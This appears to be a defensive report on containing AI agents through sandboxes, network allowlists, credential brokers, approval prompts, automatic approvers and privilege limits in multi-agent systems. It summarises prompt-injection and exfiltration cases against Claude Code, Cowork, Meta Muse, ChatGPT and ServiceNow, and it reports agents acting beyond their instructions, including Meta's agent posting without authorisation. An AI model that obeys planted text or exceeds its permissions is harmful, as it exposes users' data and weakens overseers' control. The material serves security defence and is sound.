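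Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company that develops Claude uses all three. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a container on Anthropic's servers, whose files last only for the session. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's own computer. Its sandbox lets it read files but write only in the project folder, and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, which does general office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could see little beyond the folder the user had chosen. (Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default.)

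Cowork can open a shared folder as read-only, read-and-write, or read-and-write without deletion. An agent that only summarises contracts needs the read-only setting. A shortcut in a shared folder can point to a file outside that folder, so the software also has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks whether the agent may open it.

A reviewer should check which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while its file tools and any MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. The chip company NVIDIA points out that a control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it, so the agent must not be able to choose whether to use the sandbox.

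Isolation also limits what the security team can observe. The security software that companies install on staff computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic let administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Approved network destinations

An agent's sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

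Few useful agents can work without network access, so administrators usually list the destinations an agent may reach. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's policy for its own staff when they use Codex, the company's programming agent. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An agent can leak files even when it can reach only approved addresses. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that planted text in a shared folder could lead Claude to upload other files from the folder to a stranger's Anthropic account, which the network check allowed because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token, which ties them to the user's account. It now describes an approved domain as a "capability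 grant", because the agent gains every function available at that address. For example, approving a file-sharing site lets the agent upload to anyone's account there unless something also checks the account.

### Credentials outside the agent's reach

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise in which an employee received a prompt by email and gave it to Claude Code. The prompt contained an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that detect departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

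A credential broker, like the one Hartman proposes, keeps the secret out of the agent's environment. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a design in which a separate component issues a token to the process running each tool, and that process makes the call through a network proxy. The model can request a calendar entry without the token entering its context window. Microsoft says elsewhere that its first design for one agent followed a pattern from coding assistants and kept the control software, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on the same machine, but that it then moved code execution off that machine.

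The same idea works for payments. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can pay with a card number that works only once, so if a shop leaks the number, nobody can reuse it. But Kale's objection to identity controls also applies to a broker, because the broker cannot verify whether anyone asked for the action.

### Browser agents

Web browsers already have strong barriers between sites. Under the same-origin policy, a script on a page from one origin (a combination of protocol, domain name and port) generally cannot read pages from another. If a person has a bank account open in one tab and a recipe site in another, the recipe site's code cannot read the balance. The browser also stores a cookie for the bank, a small piece of data that the bank uses to identify who has logged in.

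An agent built into the browser can read a recipe page and a bank page into one context window and open further pages with the user's cookies. Text on the recipe page can then influence what the agent does at the bank, even though the pages never exchange data directly. The agent's requests look to the bank like ordinary requests from its customer.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security company Trail of Bits examines several such browsers, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It identifies four ways data can improperly cross between these zones.

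| Class | What crosses the boundary | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the conversation | The agent reads a web page or attachment |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the conversation | The agent reads the user's mailbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation changes a site or the browser's records | The agent logs in somewhere |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address |

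The lethal trifecta combines exposure to injected instructions (INJECTION), access to private data (CTX_IN) and a way to send that data out (CTX_OUT). REV_CTX_IN adds the ability to make changes in the user's name. CTX_IN is a privacy risk even without an attacker, because the private page usually also goes to the company that runs the model.

Trail of Bits' main short-term recommendation is to give the agent a separate browser with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but the agent can no longer use the sites where the user has logged in. The user can restore access to a site by logging in to it there. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar "logged out" mode that some developers already offer. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing a general browsing tool with a tool for each service, such as mail. This limits what a single call can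 do but may require dozens of tools.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, treating each attached file as a separate origin.

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

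Like the Rule of Two, this doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it is very restrictive. If a user asks for the price of a kettle at two shops, the agent isn't allowed to contact the second shop once it has opened the first shop's page. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as coming from many origins, so on a literal reading the agent could search but not open any of the results. An agent could still compare the shops by using a separate session for each and returning only a number from each.

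The rule also doesn't stop attacks within a single site. Social networks and workplace chat services show strangers' posts next to the user's private messages, all from one origin. The agent could read a hostile post and then act on the user's account there without breaking the rule. For such sites, a logged-out session or a narrow tool is safer.

### When one component fails

A flaw in the software that enforces a limit on an agent can make the limit useless. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, has an unusually large public record of such flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

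| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing the model's decisions to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Everything else | 45 | 9.6% |

Only 11 advisories, included in the last row, concerned the model's context window. Most of the rest were ordinary software faults in the parts around the model. The counts depend on where researchers looked and what they considered a reportable flaw, so they don't prove that prompt injection is a minor risk. But an organisation that tested only whether the model resists planted text would have missed nearly all of these flaws.

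Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the faults to the decision to give each part of OpenClaw its own way of deciding whom to trust. Each messaging connection, for example, had its own code for checking the sender. Thirteen advisories describe cases where that code accepted a display name or username, which people can change, instead of requiring the permanent account number. A single shared check could have prevented all 13 faults. The command rules had a similar weakness, because they identified a command by its text and the same command can be written in several ways.

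The container faults, by contrast, arose because OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended on how each user configured the container software. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that the containers are optional and quotes OpenClaw's documentation, which describes them as "not a perfect security boundary". Three flaws that researchers had rated separately as moderate or high could also be combined to let an outsider without an account run commands on the host computer.

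Faults in two products with more deliberate isolation became public in November 2026 and have been repaired. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual machine for each user, meant to keep one person's agent away from everyone else's data. On that machine, a second agent called Sentinel controls everything Muse sends to the internet, and a credential store lets Muse use passwords without seeing them. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the security firm NebuSec extracted private conversations without an approval prompt. NebuSec also combined flaws in Muse's browser and the operating system to take control of the whole machine, including Sentinel and the credential store.

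In this laboratory demonstration, the researchers did not reach other users' machines, so the outer boundary held. They were able to compromise Sentinel and the credential store because both were on the same machine as the agent. A broker on another machine could at least have kept the stored passwords out of reach. NebuSec says Meta fixed every weakness before publication, though Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

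In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests so that planted text has fewer ways to send out a conversation. ChatGPT can also preview web pages in a sandbox designed to stop them from reading the app's data or contacting other servers without consent. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found that content could escape the preview sandbox, after which Lockdown Mode's restrictions no longer applied to it. OpenAI fixed the fault on 18 September. Someone reviewing only Lockdown Mode could easily have missed the preview feature.

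The order of a program's startup steps can also affect security. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer first. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software generally held while the parts Anthropic had built itself failed, so buyers have good reason to ask which parts of a sandbox are custom-made.

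### Which actions to send to a person

Any set of limits that leaves the agent useful will still allow some harmful actions, and an organisation can require a person's approval for these. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and Meta has Muse ask before it sends an email or buys something.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This concept is useful for deciding where to require approval. If an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before sending limits that effect to an unsent draft. The agent will still have read sensitive records, though, and approval does not help if it has another way to send data out.

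The size of a transaction can be a poor guide to whether a person should approve it. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, so a rule based only on payment size would allow the renewal, even though it commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to enter into.

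Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a longer list of actions that its automatic approver blocks unless an exception applies or the user has clearly authorised them. The groups are a good starting point for human approval too:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as outside code or credentials it happens to find
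- skipping a review or changing something that other people share

The approver also has to understand the request. A programmer can judge most shell commands, but Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's office users to, so it gave them a fixed boundary instead. An organisation should send a change of bank details to someone in accounts, who can phone the supplier to check, and block unfamiliar system commands outright for staff who can't read them.

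### What the request should show

OpenAI lists what an access request should establish: who is acting, for whom, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify all this. A person also needs to see exactly what will change. For the purchasing agent that works for Tom, a good request might look like this:

```
WHO      Purchasing agent, acting for Tom
CHANGE   Bank account for Harlow Ltd
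OLD      Account ending 4471
NEW      Account ending 9026
TASK     "Deal with this morning's supplier emails"
SOURCE   Email from outside the company
UNDO     Possible until payments go out at 17:00
```

Software should fill in these lines from the tool call itself, because a misled agent may describe the change as a routine update. Anthropic similarly withholds Claude's explanations from its automatic approver so that Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision. The approval should apply only to this account and this change. If the agent proposes a different account number, Tom has to decide again.

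Trail of Bits suggests letting users see the exact text that goes to the model, including anything a web page hides, but expects that many will accept long documents without reading them. For long documents, highlighting the recipient and any text from outsiders is probably more useful than showing everything.

### How approval loses value with volume

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and deal with something the user cares about, so they may be a better point to ask for a decision.

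Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

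The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people protecting their own files might do better. But Anthropic's usage data suggests that frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report similar habits among OpenAI's staff. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives also knew that asking about every small action can make people approve by reflex.

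Sandboxing reduces permission requests because an agent doesn't need approval for actions that the sandbox already contains. Anthropic found that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval roughly twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Relying on interruption works only while someone is watching and can tell that the agent is doing something wrong.

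### Automatic approvers

Both companies now offer a second model that decides on requests that would otherwise go to a person. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second model, which allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

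The approver Anthropic described in March works in two stages. A fast stage checks each action and flags doubtful ones, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text planted in a web page or file does not reach it directly. The table shows how often each company's approver missed something it should have stopped.

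| Test | Approver | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after repairs | Anthropic | 7% |
| Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | OpenAI | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | OpenAI | 0.7% |

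The first row comes closest to everyday mistakes, but it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's low figure for prompt injection covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletion and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block.

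False alarms were rare. Anthropic's approver blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, and OpenAI's refused 0.9% of the real requests it reviewed.

In the direct comparison with people, the automatic approver stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it allowed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic approver. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

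Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's approver judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. An agent that deletes the user's work inside the sandbox never triggers a review.

### A day's requests

Suppose 50 employees each receive 100 requests a day from their agents, which makes 5,000, and 10 of the 5,000 are harmful. The harmful share is invented, because no company has published a real one. Suppose also that people stop 17% of harmful requests among their first 50 of the day and 5% among the rest, roughly as in Anthropic's study. If the harmful requests are spread evenly, people stop

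5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.1

and approve the other 8.9. At an approval rate of 97%, they reject 150 requests, of which about 149 are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 4,990, or 99.8%, so the approval rate alone says very little about how well people are checking.

Suppose the company adds a sandbox that removes 84% of the requests, leaving 800, including all 10 harmful ones. An automatic approver with Anthropic's error rates would stop 89% of the harmful requests and wrongly block about three harmless ones.

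| Arrangement | Requests people see each day | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 5,000 | 8.9 |
| Sandbox, and people review the rest | 800 | 8.3 |
| Sandbox and automatic approver, whose refusals stand | 0 | 1.1 |
| The same, but people may overrule each refusal | 12 | 8.5 |

Showing reviewers fewer requests barely reduces the number of harmful approvals, because even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. The sandbox is still useful because it limits what the agent can do without asking and how far a mistake can spread.

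The last row assumes that people uphold only 17% of the correct refusals, so the number of harmful actions is 10 × (1 − 0.89 × 0.17) ≈ 8.5. People would probably do better with 12 flagged requests than with thousands of ordinary ones. Even so, a company shouldn't put an easy "allow anyway" button next to each refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI return the refusal to the agent first, so it can look for a safer method. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

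A company could use the time this saves for the few decisions that need a person, such as new contracts and changed bank details. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also recommends reserving approvals for decisions that warrant them.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

A person can also carry out an agent's suggestion with permissions the agent lacks. At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent posted an answer without authorisation. A second employee followed its incorrect advice, and for nearly two hours engineers could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see.

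The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists the case under 18 March. Meta rated it Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach. It also reports that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had used the access.

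The agent crossed one boundary itself, by posting without approval. The data became exposed only when the employee acted, using their own permissions. A map of the agent's access would not have included the systems the employee changed, and no sandbox around the agent would have prevented the change.

Meta replied that a human could also have given bad advice. Information Age's *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* quotes the company as saying that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Both points are fair, but a colleague who posts an answer has normally decided to vouch for it, whereas the engineer using the agent had not approved this post.

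Requiring that approval would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error, but only if the engineer knew the subject. A check on the change itself would be more dependable. When a change would give more people access to sensitive systems, a second person responsible for those systems should approve it, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it.

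## Passing authority from one agent to another

In the Meta incident, an employee acted on an agent's advice using permissions the agent didn't have. Another agent can take the employee's place, and then there may be no person in the exchange.

Companies often divide work among agents with different tools. For example, a support assistant may ask a billing agent to find an invoice and a mail agent to send it. An agent can pass on the request as a direct message, a broadcast to every agent in the system, a summary, or a note in shared memory. The request should include limits on how much of the original user's authority the next agent may use, as well as the conditions on which people shared the data, but plain text doesn't convey either reliably.

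### When a weaker agent asks a stronger one

Ji and colleagues showed that a request can gain authority when one agent passes it to another. In their test, a user adds an outside supplier's search agent to a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has no tool for the locks, but hidden instructions from its supplier make it ask the other agents to open the front door, and the lock agent opens it.

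This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with a language model in place of the compiler. The lock agent had the authority but couldn't check from the message whether the homeowner had asked for anything. The supplier doesn't have to be dishonest, because text planted in a search result could make a trustworthy search agent send the same request. Ji and colleagues reproduced the problem in a system that broadcasts messages to all agents and in one where agents write to each other directly.

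### ServiceNow's Now Assist agents

A similar weakness in a commercial product became public in November 2025. ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task. AppOmni, a security company, tested them with an account that could create help-desk tickets but not read other people's. Text in a ticket from that account led an administrator's ticket-sorting agent to recruit a more powerful agent for managing records. The second agent copied a restricted ticket into the one the account could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

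Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. Here the administrator started it and was allowed to read both tickets, so a check on the user's permissions would have passed. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

Three defaults made this possible. The available language models supported discovery of other agents, the software put agents on the same chat channel into one team, and it made each newly published agent discoverable. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, accordingly lists the finding as risk research and not as an incident. (CyberScoop describes a separate flaw in Now Assist, which ServiceNow did patch.)

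ServiceNow has a point, since agents that cooperate must be able to call on each other. But a customer who never opened these settings had a team of agents whose combined powers nobody had approved. AppOmni recommends four changes:

- Run tools that change records or send mail in supervised mode, so that the user approves each action.
- Leave off the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. It is off by default.
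- Put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original task. AppOmni sells a product for this.

Separate teams are probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because people often approve dangerous requests. ServiceNow also lets customers restrict who can discover or invoke each agent, according to the AI Agent Index.

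### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *Rogue Agent* (Varonis, 7 July 2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add their own Python code to a chatbot through a feature called Code Blocks. Within a Google Cloud project, all chatbots that used this feature ran their code in one shared environment, which Google managed.

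Code from one chatbot could alter the environment that all the chatbots shared. Someone with permission to edit a single chatbot could therefore read live conversations with the others and make those chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The customer's logs didn't record the change, and the environment could reach the internet even if the customer had set up a network perimeter to prevent this.

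The flaw was serious, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that it affected only organisations using Code Blocks, and that the attacker would realistically be an insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported it in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Neither company knows of any customer who was harmed. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) quotes Google as saying that customers needed to take no action, but Varonis reports that both companies recommend checking past edits for suspicious changes.

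### Grouping agents by privilege

The Now Assist and Dialogflow cases both suggest that a reviewer should treat agents that can call on each other or share an environment as one agent with all their tools, and ask whether anyone would have approved that agent. An agent that reads tickets from the public should not be in a team with one that can edit any record. By Varonis' account, a company could have protected its payments chatbot from a developer who could edit only its opening-hours chatbot by keeping the two in separate Google Cloud projects.

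Grouping agents complicates some tasks that need agents from two groups, because a person or a narrow tool has to pass the request between the groups. For example, the ticket-sorting agent could have a tool that only sets a ticket's category, instead of access to the agent that edits records.

### Authority that can only shrink

Within a group, the system can limit each request to what the task needs. Suppose Maya, in sales, asks an assistant to tell a customer when an order will arrive. The assistant looks up the date and asks a records agent to find the customer's address and arrange the message. The records agent then asks a mail agent to send it.

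Maya may read orders and invoices, read and edit customers' contact details, and send mail to customers. Call this set U. The task needs only three of these permissions, so the assistant starts with a grant, D₁, that contains those three. Each agent may pass on all or part of the grant it received, but may never add to it:

D₃ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₁ ⊆ U

If Aₖ is the set of permissions that agent k has of its own, what it may do for Maya is

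Eₖ = Dₖ ∩ Aₖ

| Agent | Its own permissions (A) | Grant it receives (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read orders, read invoices | Read orders, read contacts, send mail |
| Records agent | Read contacts, edit contacts, read credit reports | Read contacts, send mail |
| Mail agent | Send mail, read anyone's mail, delete anyone's mail | Send mail |

The assistant has no mail tool, but its grant includes sending mail so that it can pass this permission on. A simpler rule that limited every agent to the permissions all three share would leave them with none, because A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ is empty.

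The next table compares the shrinking grant with two common designs. In one, each agent uses all its own permissions. In the other, the system also checks each action against Maya's permissions.

| Agent | Own permissions only (A) | Checked against Maya's (U ∩ A) | Shrinking grant (D ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read orders, read invoices | Read orders, read invoices | Read orders |
| Records agent | Read contacts, edit contacts, read credit reports | Read contacts, edit contacts | Read contacts |
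| Mail agent | Send mail, read anyone's mail, delete anyone's mail | Send mail | Send mail |
| Permissions in use | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A planted note in the customer's order could lead the assistant to ask the records agent to change the customer's address. If the records agent considers only its own permissions, it can make the change. Checking Maya's permissions doesn't help, because she is allowed to edit contacts. The shrinking grant stops the change because D₁ never included editing contacts. It would also have stopped the copying in AppOmni's test, because a grant to read one ticket and set its category doesn't allow any agent later in the chain to open another ticket, even if the administrator can.

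Shrinking the grant doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions that remain. The mail agent could still send the wrong text or write to the wrong customer. The records agent can reduce the second risk by limiting the grant to the address it found, if that address is correct. An agent that needs more access than it was given must ask Maya, or whatever software wrote the first grant, which will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

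Software outside the models has to stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has. During token exchange, an authorisation server can refuse to issue a token broader than the one it receives. The token exchange standard leaves this to the server's policy, so an administrator has to configure it. Some token formats, such as macaroons, build the limit into the token. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction, but nobody can remove one that an earlier holder added.

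### A signed record of the chain

The mail agent's system also needs to know that the request really began with Maya. A record of the chain can show this:

```
1  Maya           to  assistant       read orders, read contacts, send mail
2  assistant      to  records agent   read contacts, send mail
3  records agent  to  mail agent      send mail
```

Software signs each line of the record together with the previous line's signature, so altering a line invalidates everything after it. The mail system can then check that each grant gives no more authority than the one before it. After an incident, investigators can use the same record to find the handoff where a request changed.

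In the token exchange standard's simpler version, a token can list earlier agents in the chain as well as the current one. Services must decide access from only the user and the current agent, so listing the earlier agents helps with auditing more than with enforcement.

A valid record doesn't show that anyone wanted the action, so Kale's objection to identity controls applies here too.

### Summaries that lose the rules

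Data passed along a chain of agents can lose the conditions attached to it even when every agent stays within its permissions. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this without an attacker. The researchers wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent hands over facts that the next agent needs, along with a private detail and rules for its use. Each of the 72 rules covered who may know something, what to leave out of a report, what is still unconfirmed, or who shared something in private.

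Another model then judged how well each rule survived in the handoff. It scored rule i as sᵢ = 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it dropped it. For a scenario with a set M of rules, rule survival is the average:

σ_b = (1/|M|) Σ sᵢ

A handoff that keeps one rule and drops the other scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues scored the necessary facts on the same scale. The table shows the average rule survival for each form of handoff.

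| Form of handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended summary | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Short summary | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Summary, with an instruction to keep the rules | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with separate sections for facts and context | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed fields for facts, rules and context | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.557 |

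The sectioned template and the instruction to keep the rules did best overall. Typed fields did surprisingly badly, so giving rules their own field doesn't ensure that a model fills it in properly. In the 25-word handoffs, the models dropped rules to make room for facts, and fact survival was at least 0.97 for all three. Rules about who had shared something in private had the lowest survival, at 0.285 for GPT-5-mini and 0.075 for DeepSeek, while rules about who may know something stayed above 0.8 for both.

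The original conversations averaged only 29 words, and most handoffs without a strict word limit were longer than the conversations they summarised. Real agents condense far more text. When Wang and colleagues applied the same measure to 493 records from another research group's privacy test, rule survival under compression fell to 0.28, so the main experiment may understate the problem.

They also tested whether the wording of a rule affects what the next agent discloses. They gave that agent the private detail with a rule, varied how strongly the rule was worded, and asked for something that other people would read. The table shows how many of 48 outputs disclosed the detail, counting paraphrases and strong hints.

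| Rule attached to the detail | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 | 31 |
| A polite request not to disclose it | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| A direct order not to disclose it | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For GPT-5-mini, a vague caution works little better than no rule, but even a polite request works fairly well if it specifies what to withhold. Agents rarely supply a missing rule themselves. They did so in only three of 40 handoffs written without any privacy cue.

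Splitting work between agents isn't always worse for privacy. When a single agent read the whole conversation, including the rules, it disclosed the private detail in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. After a handoff with an explicit rule, the figures were 2 and 1. Both counts looked for exact phrases and known aliases. A clear written rule seems to help more than access to the original discussion.

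Longer chains of handoffs can lose more of the rules. Over three handoffs in which each agent recalled only part of what it had received, rule survival fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek. Disclosures didn't rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the private detail too. A test that counts only disclosures could therefore miss the loss of the rules.

### Sending the rules with the facts

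Wang and colleagues also tried a structured message that names the permitted audience for each fact. In plain notation, one might look like this:

```
FACT       Dana is unavailable on Tuesday from 10 to 11
MAY GO TO  scheduler, project team

FACT       The reason is a medical appointment
MAY GO TO  nobody
```

With these lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek disclosed the private detail in none of 48 outputs, and Qwen3 disclosed it in four. The agents still completed their tasks. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, so the experiment does not show that agents can produce correct ones. When the researchers put errors in 5% of the entries, two or three outputs disclosed the detail, and with errors in 30%, between 11 and 15 did. Reversing the meaning of the lists raised disclosures to 44 for GPT-5-mini, so the protection came from correct entries rather than the format.

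The alternatives were weaker. Asking models to preserve the rules, in various formats, still led to disclosures in 58 of 288 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 42 for DeepSeek. Deleting the forbidden phrases from each handoff removed every exact match, but two outside reviewers both still found a disclosure in 10 of the 130 outputs they checked. For example, an agent might no longer name the medical appointment but still mention a health matter.

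In all these tests, the final agent had access to the private detail, and the researchers relied on that agent to follow the list. Ordinary software could instead apply the label check from information flow control at the handoff, removing any fact whose list doesn't include the next agent before that agent reads the message. The scheduler needs only the fact that Dana is busy, not the reason.

### What agents pick up from each other

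Agents that share a forum or channel may also copy each other's behaviour. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network with 2,533 agents in 124 communities over 25 days. Each agent represented an invented person with about 97 recorded details, and ran on GPT-5 or one of its two smaller versions. Although nobody asked the agents to reveal anything, about 2,500 of their 111,209 posts and replies disclosed private information.

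A reply disclosed something private 12.8% of the time when the reply before it had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues describe this as contagion. Some of the eightfold difference probably comes from the topic, though. Consecutive replies may both disclose something private just because the agents are introducing themselves, and the disclosure rate was over 16% in the community for introductions but under 2% in some technical ones.

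In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the network. In some copies, they had added popular posts in which other agents casually revealed details about their owners. Instructing the agents not to disclose private information reduced the number of posts that did so by 79% for GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482), but by only 24% for GPT-5-mini and 20% for GPT-4o. The researchers treat their counts as an upper limit because the model that judged the posts could only approximate what was proper to share.

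An organisation can avoid much of this risk by keeping agents that hold personal data out of open channels. If such an agent has to take part, the organisation can give it only the details required for that channel.

Private conversations between two agents show a different pattern. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended the CIMemories benchmark to 4,410 combinations of a sender, a receiver and a task, such as writing to a landlord. Each agent could see only its own user's details. The study tested seven open models as senders and five as receivers, and measured the percentage of task-inappropriate details that the sender revealed in full.

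The effect of conversation length on leakage depended on the model. Lengthening the conversation from one turn to six tripled the leakage rate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from about 1.6% to 4.9%. It made no difference for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Even a low rate can mean several disclosures, because each person had about 147 recorded details. If 100 of them were improper to share for a task, a rate of 4.9% would mean about five disclosures in one conversation. In the six-turn conversations, nearly every model leaked most in the first turn or two, so limiting length would not prevent much of the leakage.

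Senders that shared more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Qwen3-4B-Thinking shared 40.5% of what its tasks required and leaked 4.0% of what it should have withheld, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 25.7% and leaked 0.9%. Versions that reason before answering leaked slightly more than those that don't. Size had no consistent effect. The largest Qwen model leaked less than the smallest ones, but the larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one. All seven models are small or old by current standards, so these comparisons may not hold for the best models.

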